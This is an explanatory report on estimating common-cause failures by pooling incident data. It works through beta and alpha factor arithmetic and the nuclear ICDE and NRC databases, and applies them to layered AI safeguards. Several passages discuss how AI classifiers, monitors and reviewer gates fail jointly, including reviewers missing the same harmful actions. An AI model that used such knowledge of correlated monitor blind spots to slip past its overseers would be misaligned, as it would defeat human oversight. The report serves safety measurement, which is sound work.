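# Pooling failure incidents across AI developers to estimate shared failure modes

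## Why one operator cannot measure its own shared failures

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause directly makes two or more components fail, at once or within a short interval. Reliability engineers study these failures because safety systems depend on redundancy. A nuclear plant has several emergency diesel generators so that one broken generator does not leave it without power, but a single cause that disables all of them removes that protection. Such events are rare, so several countries pool their plants' records to estimate how often redundant equipment fails together. AI developers also layer protective measures and would need to know how often all of them fail at once.

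### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose two safeguards stand between a dangerous request to an AI system and a harmful result. A safeguard here is any measure meant to stop an AI failure from causing harm, such as a classifier, a monitor, an isolated test environment or a human review. Each safeguard fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to work. If the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

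Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable both. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor: the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with the rest of its group. Write Q for the failure probability of one safeguard and β for the beta factor. The probability that both fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the probability of a failure from shared causes, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other term is the probability that two separate failures happen to coincide, 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 1.1 in 1,000. Testing each safeguard alone and multiplying the results would underestimate this total by a factor of about eleven.

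Even a beta factor of 0.01 makes joint failure of these two safeguards twice as likely as independence predicts. The relative error from assuming independence also grows as the safeguards improve. If each one fails only once in 1,000 demands and the beta factor stays at 0.1, independence predicts one joint failure in a million demands, while the formula gives about one in 10,000. Adding a third safeguard to the original pair hardly helps if the shared causes disable it too. It lowers the joint failure rate from 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000 demands, while independence predicts one in a million.

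*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about protection barriers in general. When each barrier has a small probability of failing, even a modest common-cause contribution can account for most of the probability that they fail together. The paper discusses building the barriers on different technologies, signal paths or power sources, which can reduce what they have in common.

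Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the two extremes for AI. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, the joint probability is still 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Applying a beta factor of 0.1 to the same example gives a joint probability of about 0.01, or once in 100 cases.

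### Groups, root causes and coupling factors

Every beta factor applies to a particular component group, which is a set of similar components that do the same job and are exposed to the same causes. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the groups in the international nuclear database as similar components that perform the same function in the same system of the same plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds that "similar" usually refers to mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment.

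The root cause is why a component failed, and the coupling factor is what let the same cause reach the others. Suppose a technician misreads a maintenance procedure and leaves a pump unable to start. The misreading is the root cause. If the same technician services the other pumps in the group that week, the shared technician is the coupling factor. If a different person serviced each pump, the mistake could still happen, but it would be more likely to affect only one pump. Chatri and colleagues point out that components in a group normally go through the same procedure, often carried out by the same people, so they regard a mix of personnel in testing and maintenance as a possible defence.

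The shared cause can also be a violent event from outside. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only a low-voltage switch held. Multiplying the mechanisms' failure rates from ordinary handling would have poorly predicted what happened that day. The mechanisms were probably not a component group in the strict sense, since they were not copies of one device. AI safeguards often differ in kind too.

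### Why AI developers face the question

Ee and colleagues told the Goldsboro story to argue for defence-in-depth in AI, the practice of never relying on a single layer of protection. Developers are now adopting it to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a typical deployment as having an input filter and a second model that classifies prompts or responses, sometimes with a detector that reads the main model's internal activity.

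*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of safeguards but nobody says how much each layer helps. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that earlier work inferred the safeguards' independence from how different they look, instead of estimating it.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested gates that approve or block AI agents' actions. Two AI reviewers missed the same harmful actions nearly five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. When one AI reviewer was paired with a filter made of fixed text-matching rules, their misses were close to independent. How often safeguards fail together therefore depends on which ones a developer combines, and it cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates alone. Yang found only one earlier study that had measured such correlation in a stack of AI defences.

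Yang's experiment shows that one researcher with a labelled test set can measure joint failure, which is a fair objection to the need for pooling. The method worked because each reviewer missed enough test cases that many misses coincided. But the result holds for those test cases, and no attacker was adapting to Yang's gates. A test set also cannot measure the frequency of causes that nobody put into it, such as a software update that silently switches off two monitors. Those causes appear only in operation, where they may be rare. They may also go unnoticed, because an event that every safeguard misses may trigger no alarm.

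### How long one operator would wait

To turn a count of failures into a rate, an analyst needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in demands, hours or group-years, where one group-year is one component group observed for one year. Three joint failures in ten group-years is a rate a thousand times higher than three in ten thousand group-years.

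In the worked example, with a beta factor of 0.1, a shared cause disables both safeguards about once in 1,000 demands. Standby equipment that has to work only in a monthly test would take about 83 years to reach 1,000 demands.

Chatri and colleagues report a similar figure for real nuclear equipment, about 0.010 events per group-year in the international database. At that rate, an operator with one group would wait about a century, on average, for an event. Pooling data from two hundred such groups would yield about two events a year.

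Even that overstates how often groups fail outright, because the 0.010 includes impairments: events in which the shared cause only degraded some components, or in which a failure was just beginning. Of the 2,197 events in the database, collected over 209,430 group-years, 173 were complete common-cause failures, meaning that every component in the group failed. Another 267 were partial, with at least two components failed but not all. Complete failures thus come to about one in 1,200 group-years. The expected numbers of events at these rates are:

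| Exposure | Events of any kind | Complete failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 group for 1 year | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| 1 group for 40 years | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 200 groups for 1 year | 2 | 0.17 |
| 200 groups for 10 years | 20 | 1.7 |

An operator that has seen no events has learned little about how often they occur. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, ten years without one in a single group are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any rate up to about 0.3 a year, which is thirty times the pooled average. After those ten years, the operator still cannot tell a very good group from one that will suffer a joint impairment every three or four years on average.

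The once-a-century figure is an average over very different machines. In the same data, diesel generators had an event about once in 18 group-years and fans about once in 400. An operator of diesels might see one or two events in a working lifetime, which is still too few to estimate how often an event disables the whole group.

A whole country can also have too few events to estimate shared failures reliably. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, count 164 common-cause events at US plants in the five years from 1997 to 2001, 25 of them complete, but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020, 2 of them complete. The decline is presumably good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect that it will make the parameters increasingly hard to estimate and that analysts may need a new method. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA),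 on its page *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, likewise justifies pooling data across countries by saying that one country's experience is not enough to evaluate these failures comprehensively.

None of this establishes the corresponding rate for AI safeguards, which could be much higher. If it is, each developer could learn more from its own records. But a developer cannot tell from a short clean record whether the rate is higher, for the reason just given.

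### Joint failure within a system and across developers

The phrase "shared failure" can refer to two kinds of failure, and one cause can produce both. In a within-system joint failure, several safeguards of one system fail together, as when a flaw blinds both the classifier and the monitor at one company. In a cross-developer joint failure, one cause produces failures at several developers. An attack technique that gets past the classifiers of five companies in the same week is an example, even if each company's other safeguards hold.

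A pooled average does not distinguish failures that occur independently at each developer from failures that strike every developer at once. Suppose twenty developers each have one group of safeguards that fails jointly once in ten years on average. If the causes are unrelated, the industry sees about two joint failures a year, scattered among the twenty. If one cause strikes all twenty at once, the industry sees twenty joint failures together about every ten years. Each developer's own rate is the same in both cases, and so is the industry's long-run average of two a year. But the risk to the public is very different, because nineteen developers are usually working normally during a scattered failure, while none are when a shared cause strikes.

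Pooling can also estimate a within-system rate only to the extent that the developers' failures have different causes. If the causes are unrelated, five years of records from the twenty developers will contain about ten separate events, enough for a rough estimate. If all the failures share one cause, the same records will more likely than not contain no events. If they contain any, it will probably be one event recorded twenty times, and treating those entries as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

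Nuclear pooling mainly estimates the within-system quantity, which is how often components in a group inside one plant fail together, although the data come from many plants. The US database is narrower and collects events separately for each reactor unit. Some risk models nevertheless apply the resulting numbers to equipment in different units. Ma and colleagues report a concern that this exaggerates the risk, because analysts believe that coupling is weaker between units than within one in most cases. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the database for the NRC, plans to search for events site by site for a few kinds of equipment, including emergency diesel generators, and to estimate separate cross-unit parameters from them. The NEA also lists a separate report on 87 events that affected more than one unit, with causes in common design, organisation and environment.

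Coupling plausibly weakens with distance for pumps and generators in different buildings. AI developers may train on much of the same data and face the same attackers, so assuming the same of them would require separate evidence.

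## How the nuclear industry records common-cause events

In the early 1990s several countries were collecting data on common-cause failures, but they used different criteria and described events in different languages. In 1994 some of them set up a working group to agree on what counts as a common-cause failure and how to record one. The group's work became the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which maintains the database of 2,197 events. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), took on the project in 1997. The first formal term began in 1998, according to the ICDE Project's *Project introduction* (2023).

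Nine countries take part in the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 2026: Canada, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. They operate 202 reactor units, about 48 per cent of the world's total. In 2018, Brück, Johanson and colleagues counted 281 units in twelve countries in *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. Korea, the Netherlands and Spain no longer take part.

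Each country has a national coordinator, usually at its nuclear regulator. The coordinators sit on a management board that meets twice a year, approves the budget and the coding guidelines, and admits new members. The Swedish consultancy AFRY, formerly ES Konsult, has run the database as the operating agent since the project began. It checks that each submission follows the guidelines and works with the national coordinator to verify the data. It is not supposed to change a country's event data unless that country's coordinator has reviewed the event.

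The NEA lists a budget of 155,000 euros a year for the current phase, which ends in December 2026. Each country also pays for its own data collection, which is presumably the larger expense.

### What an event record contains

An event record includes a written description of what the plant was doing, how staff discovered the problem, what damage they found and what they did about it. An analyst then translates the description into codes. The main fields in OECD NEA's *ICDE General Coding Guidelines* (2004) are:

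| Field | What the analyst enters |
| --- | --- |
| Component states | For each exposed component: complete failure, degraded, incipient failure or working |
| Root cause | One of nine codes, such as human actions, procedure inadequacy or abnormal environmental stress |
| Coupling factor | Shared hardware, operation or environment, with finer codes such as "same maintenance procedure" |
| Shared cause factor | Confidence that the impairments had the same cause: high, medium, low or none |
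| Time factor | How close together the impairments occurred |
| Detection | How staff found each impairment, for example in a test, from the control room or when the plant needed the component |
| Corrective action | What the operator did to prevent a recurrence |

Suppose a wiring error would have stopped two of three pumps from starting. The analyst records two complete failures and one working pump, even if nobody tried to start the pumps, because the error made failure certain.

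Judging whether two failures had the same cause is often harder. In one example from the guidelines, two valves stuck, one apparently from wear and the other from misalignment. An investigation found that the repair instructions were inadequate. Following them could have left both valves misaligned and caused the wear, so the analyst's confidence in a shared cause is medium. In another example, two pumps leaked water, one from a loose fitting and the other from a missing part in a different fitting. Poor training might explain both leaks, but this is speculative, so the analyst records low confidence.

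If a description is vague, the analyst codes the component as completely failed by default. If a report contains no information about causes, the analyst enters high confidence in a shared cause. These defaults are sensible for a safety engineer who would rather overstate a danger than miss it, but they make poorly documented events look more like common-cause failures than well documented ones.

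The time factor depends on how often the plant tests its equipment. A standby pump can fail weeks before anyone notices, so the date of discovery is only the latest possible date of failure. Two failures found six weeks apart count as close together if staff test each pump every two months. If they test each pump weekly, the second pump has passed several tests since the first failure, and analysts normally leave the pair out of the database. An analyst therefore needs information about the group of pumps, such as its test interval, as well as about the event.

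### Records of groups, including those without failures

The project's other kind of record describes a component group, which ICDE calls an observed population. It lists the number of components, their manufacturer, the system they belong to, the test interval, and whether staff stagger the tests or run them in sequence. A statistical part gives the start and end dates of observation and the number of independent failures, meaning those without a shared cause. Countries can also enter hours of exposure and numbers of demands.

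These records can be used to calculate rates because they include groups that had no events. The database contains more events for centrifugal pumps (460) than for diesel generators (394), but countries observed the pump groups for 40,242 group-years and the diesel groups for only 7,259, so the rate for diesels is almost five times the rate for pumps.

Analysts also need the count of independent failures to calculate the beta factor, the fraction of component failures that are shared, because they can't get it from joint failures alone. Suppose that in five events both components of a pair failed, making ten component failures. If the same pairs also had ten independent failures, half of all component failures were shared and the beta factor is 0.5. If they had 190 independent failures, the beta factor is 0.05.

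These counts are less reliable than they appear. Under the 2004 guidelines, a country could enter an actual count for the group, an average across similar plants, or an estimate from a generic failure rate, with a flag to show which. Group size can also involve judgement. For motor-operated valves, the event reviewer decided after each event which valves the cause had threatened.

One category in the database, cross-component events, has no exposure. In these events, one failure mechanism, such as a fault in the plant's internal power supply, affects several component groups at once, sometimes of different types. Chatri and colleagues report nine of these events and zero group-years. Analysts can use the nine events to decide which failures a risk model should include, but they can't calculate a rate from them.

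Exposure is only useful if the list of events for the same period is complete. If a country submitted all its group-years but only half its events, its apparent rate would be half the true one. Every participant therefore has to submit a formal completeness statement, which gives analysts grounds to treat ten years without a reported event as ten years in which none occurred. Access to other countries' data also depends on completeness rather than the number of events submitted.

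The statement is still an assurance by the country that collected the data. Chatri and colleagues write that analysts may expect the data to be complete and accurate. OECD NEA's *ICDE Project Report* (2025) nevertheless advises them to check whether the events cover all of a country's experience and whether the group-years match. A country can also follow its own reporting rules honestly and fully but leave out minor impairments that another country would report.

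### Impairments and the rules for coding them

The database includes an impairment if a shared cause affected two or more components over a relevant period, usually two inspection intervals. Analysts code a pump with a hot bearing as degraded because it still works but may not last through an emergency. They code a small leak that could grow as incipient. They also use the incipient code for a component that never failed if the operator replaced one of its parts because another component in the group had failed.

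About four-fifths of the events (1,757 of 2,197) are neither complete nor partial common-cause failures. These events let analysts study what stopped a shared cause from disabling the whole group. In some cases, staff at one unit heard about a similar problem elsewhere and then found a hidden fault that ordinary testing had missed.

An event counts as a complete failure, rather than one of these lesser events, only if every component failed and the analyst rated both the time factor and the shared cause factor "high".

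General guidelines define the fields and codes, and a separate guide for each component type defines its boundaries. A pump, for instance, includes its motor and circuit breaker but not a control circuit that also operates other equipment. If one country counted a failed control circuit as a pump failure and another didn't, their pump data would differ even if their pumps were equally reliable. The component guides also settle recurring disputes. A missed inspection isn't a pump failure, and a valve that moves too slowly hasn't failed if it reaches the right position.

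The project has had to revise these rules repeatedly. OECD NEA's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines* (2012) lists eight revisions between December 2004 and August 2010, most of them after steering-group meetings. The project first defined a complete common-cause failure in the guidelines in 2007, nine years after formal operation began. The current version is Issue 5, from April 2026.

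Adding a component type is slow. Members draft a guideline, comment on it, test it on a small collection of data and approve it before they begin the full data exchange. According to Chatri and colleagues, getting from the first draft to the exchange takes 1.5 to 2 years. Resolving the remaining problem cases and publishing a report takes another 2 to 4 years, so the first public report on a new component type can come up to six years after the first draft.

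### The contents in 2026

The table below shows what the database contained at the end of March 2026, with the largest and most unusual categories listed separately. The last column gives rates calculated from the counts that Chatri and colleagues report.

| Category | Events | Complete | Partial | Group-years | Events per 100 group-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 44 | 40,242 | 1.1 |
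| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 21 | 7,259 | 5.4 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 44 | 17,437 | 1.8 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 37 | 32,497 | 0.6 |
| Digital control systems | 10 | 5 | 0 | 59 | 17 |
| Cross-component events | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| All categories | 2,197 | 173 | 267 | 209,430 | 1.0 |

Even the records of complete failures appear to be revised over time. In November 2017, Brück and colleagues listed 51 complete pump failures in an older version of this table. By February 2022 the number had fallen to 47, although the total number of pump events had risen from 399 to 444. The project must have recoded or removed some of the complete failures.

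The overall rate has also changed, from about 0.015 events per group-year in the 2025 report, which used data up to February 2022, to 0.010 now. The number of events grew by only 6 per cent, so for the rate to have really fallen, recorded group-years must have grown much more. The older figure may also have been out of date already, since Brück and colleagues gave the same one in 2018. Anyone who uses the overall rate should check how the project counted exposure.

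Digital instrumentation and control systems are the closest equivalent in the database to software safeguards. They process measurements such as pressure and can trigger a reactor shutdown. If redundant channels run the same program, any fault in it is present in all of them, so one would expect a large share of failures to be complete.

Half of the ten digital events were complete failures, compared with 8 per cent of events in the whole database. Taken literally, five complete failures in 59 group-years is about one every twelve group-years, roughly a hundred times the average rate for all equipment.

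It would not be accurate to call that a settled rate, for two reasons.

Even if the sample is representative, five events in 59 group-years are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with anything from one complete failure in 5 group-years to one in 36. The 202 units would accumulate 59 group-years in less than four months if each had just one digital group, so the recorded exposure is probably a small part of the total, and it may not be representative. If countries began with the groups in which they already knew of failures, the calculated rate is far too high.

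The share of complete failures doesn't depend on the group-years, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 50 and 8 per cent. But people are more likely to notice and report a digital failure that disables every channel. Chatri and colleagues say that ICDE's members intend to concentrate on qualitative lessons from these events, which seems right for a category that still held only four events in 2022.

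### What the pooled events revealed

ICDE's members most emphasise their finding that human actions in design and operation, rather than manufacturing defects, are the most common cause of complete failures. According to OECD NEA, almost 60 per cent of complete failures involve human failure, such as an inadequate procedure, insufficient maintenance or a mistake by staff or contractors. The members argue that they could not have learned this without detailed plant data from many sources.

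Individual cases are often mundane. At one plant, an error in a test procedure disabled the automatic start of every emergency diesel generator while staff were testing a different power supply. At another, sandblasting outside the diesel building contaminated the air supply and damaged the engines' cylinders. Staff at a third plant replaced both level transmitters on a tank without updating the calibration procedure, and neither transmitter then measured the level correctly. The routine test did not reveal the fault because it only simulated draining the tank.

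The 2004 guidelines give design, manufacture and construction a single root-cause code, so an analyst has to use the coupling factor or go back to the description to tell a design error from a manufacturing defect. The finding also applies specifically to complete failures. Among diesel events of all severities, the combined design, manufacture and construction category was the most frequent cause, while events that arose from operation were more likely to be severe.

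Of 53 events that followed plant modifications, 22 per cent were complete failures, nearly three times the share in the whole database. The project recommends modifying redundant equipment at different times, so that a test can expose a mistake before it is repeated in every component. A study of 59 events that routine tests could not detect attributed 58 per cent to inadequate procedures and none to infrequent testing. The study selected events in which the test had the wrong scope or did not exist, so this result doesn't prove that test frequency is unimportant.

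Using different kinds of equipment is a common defence against shared causes of failure, but different components may contain the same part, such as one type of circuit breaker, and share its weaknesses. The ICDE Project's *ICDE Topical report* warns of this in its examination of 25 events in which one failure mechanism affected, or could have affected, several systems or component groups.

In the most recent review, analysts looked for signs of poor safety culture, a term that covers management systems as well as staff attitudes. They selected 142 events, about 7 per cent of the database. Inadequate procedures and actions by plant staff caused about 77 per cent of them, and poor work planning was the most common cultural problem. Because the event descriptions varied in detail, the analysts also rated how certain they were of each problem, from "explicitly stated" down to "low". Only 12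 events combined several problems with high certainty.

Analysts could identify poor safety culture only where the records contained enough detail, and some of their attributions were weak, so the 7 per cent does not measure how often it causes joint failures. Chatri and colleagues add that a single event is rarely enough to establish a cultural problem, because doing so requires a pattern.

### The US database

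ICDE took its definition of a common-cause event from a 1998 report on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) data system. The US approach starts with failure reports that plants have already written, including the licensee event reports that operators must send to the NRC after certain kinds of event. Analysts read the reports, decide which failures shared a cause and code them.

This saves plants from writing a new report for every event, but the original reports were not written for analyzing shared causes. According to the international guidelines, failure reports may not contain enough information to tell whether several impairments had the same cause. Event reports also omit groups in which nothing failed, so analysts have to get exposure data from another source.

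Chatri and colleagues consider public event reports too coarse for a project like ICDE. They say its success depends on collecting more detailed national data and protecting it legally, as well as on enough participating countries and a long-term commitment.

A national database has the advantage of a single regulator and one set of reporting rules. When ICDE's members tried to estimate failure parameters for diesels and pumps, they had to discard some groups and events that did not apply, and some of the remaining data sets still mixed equipment with significantly different failure rates.

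US data also have a gap in digital systems. In a review of these systems' reliability, the NRC suggests that it consider adding digital failure data to its collection and coding system.

The US and international databases are not independent checks on each other. The NRC represents the United States in ICDE, so some American events may appear in both.

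## Turning event reports into probabilities

In August 1977, plugged radiators stopped two of the three emergency diesel generators at Maine Yankee, a US nuclear plant. The third generator had not failed, but its radiator was also plugged. An analyst using this event in a risk estimate has to decide whether to treat it as a failure of two generators or, in effect, of all three.

The standard method lets the analyst assign a weight to each of the two readings of the event. Suppose the analyst gives 0.9 to the hypothesis that the plugging disabled only two generators, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it would have disabled all three. The analyst then records the event as an impact vector, [0, 0, 0.9, 0.1], whose entries are the probabilities that exactly zero, one, two and three generators failed.

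Analysts assign an impact vector to every event, add up the vectors and divide by the total number of failure events. They use the resulting ratios, called alpha factors, to estimate how often a whole group will fail. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) traces impact vectors to a set of US procedures published in 1988. Later NRC studies made them standard practice.

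### Weighing one event

The American coding scheme puts a number on each of the analyst's doubts about damage, timing and shared cause. For damage, the values are:

| Value | Condition of the component |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Failed completely |
| 0.5 | Degraded, but able to do part of its job |
| 0.1 | Slightly degraded, or beginning to fail |
| 0.01 | Formally inoperable, but with a defect that hardly affected its function |
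| 0 | Unaffected |

The analyst treats these values as failure probabilities and multiplies them. Coding the Maine Yankee generators as 1, 1 and 0.1 gives a probability of 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 that exactly two failed and 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 that all three failed, the same vector as before.

This multiplication is questionable when several components are degraded. If one cause leaves each of two paired pumps with a 0.5 probability of failing, the method gives a probability of 0.25 that both would have failed. That assumes the pumps would have failed independently, even though they had the same problem. If they would have either survived together or failed together, the right probability is 0.5.

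The timing factor, q, and the shared-cause factor, c, usually equal 1, 0.5 or 0.1 for ratings of high, medium or low in the event record. Their product is the weight on the hypothesis that the components failed in a single shared event. The remaining weight goes to the hypothesis that they failed separately.

Suppose that both pumps in a group of two failed, and the analyst gives a weight of 0.6 to a shared event and 0.4 to two unrelated failures. If the event was shared, there was one double failure, [0, 0, 1]. If the failures were unrelated, there were two single failures, which add up to [0, 2, 0]. The weighted sum is

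0.6 × [0, 0, 1] + 0.4 × [0, 2, 0] = [0, 0.8, 0.6]

The entries add up to 1.4, so they are now expected numbers of events (0.8 single failures and 0.6 double failures), not probabilities. They still give the correct number of failed pumps, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.

The result depends heavily on the ratings. If the analyst rates both factors medium, the weight on a shared event is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the vector becomes [0, 1.5, 0.25]. If both are low, the weight is 0.01 and the event adds almost nothing to the count of joint failures.

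### From counts to alpha factors

Adding up the entries for k failures across all events gives n_k, the expected number of events in which exactly k components failed. For a group of m components, the alpha factor is this number as a share of all failure events:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

As with the beta factor, the count has to include every independent failure.

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder work through an example for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. For groups of two, the US data contain 442.91 independent failures. The impact vectors add another 12.262 single failures and 7.2523 double failures. (The counts are fractions because of the weights, and because analysts rescale events from groups of other sizes.) The alpha factor for a double failure is therefore

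α_2 = 7.2523 / (442.91 + 12.262 + 7.2523) = 0.0157

About one failure event in 64 disabled both pumps. Leaving out the 442.91 independent failures would raise the estimated fraction to 0.37, about 24 times too high. If plants had reported only half of those failures, the estimate would be nearly double the true value.

Alpha factors are fractions of failure events, whereas the beta factor is a fraction of failed components. The 7.2523 double failures involve about 14.5 failed pumps, so the beta factor for the same data is 0.031, roughly twice α_2. For groups of three pumps, alpha factors also distinguish events that disable exactly two pumps (0.0110 in the pump data) from events that disable all three (0.0050).

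### From alpha factors to the failure of a system

An alpha factor describes how many components fail in a failure event, but not how often such events happen. To get a probability, analysts multiply it by Q, the failure probability of one component, which is the only part of the calculation that uses exposure. They can estimate Q much more precisely than the probability of a joint failure, because single failures are far more common. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes the hypothesis behind such "ratio models", which is that analysts can combine an average ratio from the whole industry with the failure rate of a particular system.

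Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one of them. The probability that both fail has the same form as it did for two safeguards:

Q_2 + Q_1²

where Q_2 is the probability of a shared failure and Q_1 is the probability that one pump fails independently. The value of Q_2 depends on how staff test the pumps. If they test both at the same time, Q_2 = 2α_2Q / (1 + α_2). If they stagger the tests, Q_2 = α_2Q, which is about half as much.

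A fault in a standby pump stays hidden until the next test. If staff test both pumps on the first of each month, a shared fault stays hidden for about two weeks on average. If they test one pump on the first and the other on the fifteenth, either test can reveal the fault, so the average falls to about one week. Staggering the tests has this effect only if staff check the second pump as soon as the first one fails.

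O’Connor and Mosleh assume a failure probability of 0.002 for a pump in an example of their own. With that value and the alpha factor of 0.0157, the results are:

| Assumption | Probability that both pumps fail | Roughly once in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 0.000004 | 250,000 demands |
| Shared failures, staggered tests | 0.000035 | 28,000 demands |
| Shared failures, simultaneous tests | 0.000066 | 15,000 demands |

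For larger groups with staggered tests, the probability that one particular set of k components fails together is α_kQ divided by the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components from the remaining m − 1. In a group of three, each pump belongs to two possible pairs, so analysts divide α_2Q by two. All three can fail together in only one way, so that probability is α_3Q, about 0.00001. Adding a third pump therefore makes total failure about 3.5 times less likely, compared with 500 times if failures were independent.

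### Updating an industry-wide estimate

Most types of equipment have far fewer recorded failures than pumps. If a component has failed ten times but never jointly, the formula gives an alpha factor of zero, which is too low. Analysts avoid this with a Bayesian update. They start from a prior distribution, a range of plausible values based on many types of equipment, and adjust it using the component's own failures.

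In the pump example, the prior for α_2 is a beta distribution with the parameters 0.43452 and 10.246. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the beta factor.) The parameters behave like counts, as if the analyst had already seen 0.43 double failures and 10.25 single ones. The prior mean is 0.43452 / (0.43452 + 10.246), or 0.041. To update it, the analyst adds the observed failures:

- Double failures: 0.43452 + 7.2523 = 7.6868
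- Single failures: 10.246 + 455.172 = 465.418

The new mean is 7.6868 / (7.6868 + 465.418) = 0.0162. It is close to the 0.0157 from the pump data alone because the prior has the weight of about eleven failures, compared with 462 observed ones. For the component with ten single failures and no joint ones, the same prior would give an alpha factor of 0.021, which would mostly reflect data from other equipment.

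The update also gives a 90 per cent interval, which for the pumps runs from about 0.008 to 0.027. The update treats the fractional counts as observations, so the interval leaves out any error in the analysts' weights. For groups of three or more, analysts use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each possible number of failures and which they update by the same addition.

To build the prior, analysts collect common-cause events from across the industry and rescale the partial ones to each group size. For complete failures, they instead fit a curve to the share of events that are complete at each group size, probably because rescaling would create too many complete failures in groups where nobody had observed any. They then fit a deliberately wide distribution around the resulting average.

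Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found that nobody had published this process in detail, and had to reconstruct it from a white paper written in 2010. The prior mean of α_2 for groups of two has varied considerably between versions:

| Failure data used | Prior mean |
| --- | --- |
| 1980–1995 | 0.0470 |
| 1985–2003 | 0.0309 |
| 1991–2005 | 0.0406 |
| 1991–2007 | 0.0257 |
| 1995–2005 | 0.0175 |

Adding data from 2006 and 2007 lowered the mean by more than a third. Two years could hardly change the mean of a fifteen-year record that much, so the method or the selection of events probably changed as well.

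They also found that the NRC's software still used the version based on data up to 2005, although the published reports contained the one based on data up to 2007. This made almost no difference for the pumps, where a prior with the newer mean and the same weight would have given 0.0159 instead of 0.0162. For the component with ten failures, it would have given about 0.013 instead of 0.021.

Some pump failures are probably also counted twice, once in the prior and once in the update, because the prior draws on failures of all kinds of equipment between 1991 and 2005 and the pump data start in 1997. The effect is small here because the prior has little weight.

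### Separating component types and causes

A prior that covers all equipment makes sense only if different machines have roughly similar alpha factors. Idaho National Laboratory has since found that they do not. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compare the general prior with new ones for particular component types, and the means differ substantially:

| Component type | Prior mean, compared with the general prior |
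| --- | --- |
| Pumps, generators and "other" | About 40–70 per cent lower |
| Valves | About 20–100 per cent higher |
| Strainers, which filter debris out of water | About 2–3 times higher |

The differences usually shrink after the update, especially where there are many failures to learn from, but they don't disappear. The final estimates for pumps, generators and "other" equipment are still 10 to 70 per cent lower than with the general prior. Lumping the data together had made these components look more prone to joint failure than they are, and had made strainers look less prone to it.

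Analysts can also divide failures by cause. A cause-specific alpha factor is the number of joint failures from one cause, divided by all failures from that cause. For pumps that fail to start, the estimates from 2006–2020 data are:

| Cause | α_2 |
| --- | --- |
| All causes | 0.0107 |
| Design | 0.0152 |
| Human | 0.0194 |
| Environment | 0.0347 |

The other two cause groups, internal faults of the component and "other", have lower values. The overall figure is an average of all five, weighted by how many failures each cause produces. O’Connor and Mosleh illustrate the arithmetic with invented data on pumps. Installation procedures cause 15 per cent of failures and have an alpha factor of 0.007. Maintenance causes 35 per cent, with an alpha factor of 0.03, and the environment causes 50 per cent, with one of 0.0569. The overall alpha factor is

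0.15 × 0.007 + 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.0569 = 0.04

The NRC wanted cause-specific figures mainly for judging individual incidents. Suppose humidity disables one pump and the other keeps working. To grade the incident's severity, the regulator needs the probability that the second pump would have failed too. That probability is about three times as high with the environmental alpha factor as with the overall one. Plant operators had objected that the overall figure also includes causes unrelated to the incident.

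Identifying the cause of a failure is harder. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), a critique from the electricity industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor maker Westinghouse, discusses a pump that failed in high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, and maintenance staff had earlier failed to seal the pump's control cabinet. The database accepts only one cause per event, usually the most immediate one, so this failure would count as environmental even though better maintenance might have prevented it.

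Some events also have a joint record that gives a different cause from the records of the individual failures. In one case the joint record lists a construction or installation error, while the individual records list an inadequate procedure. The same failures therefore fall in the "design" group under the joint record and the "human" group under the individual records.

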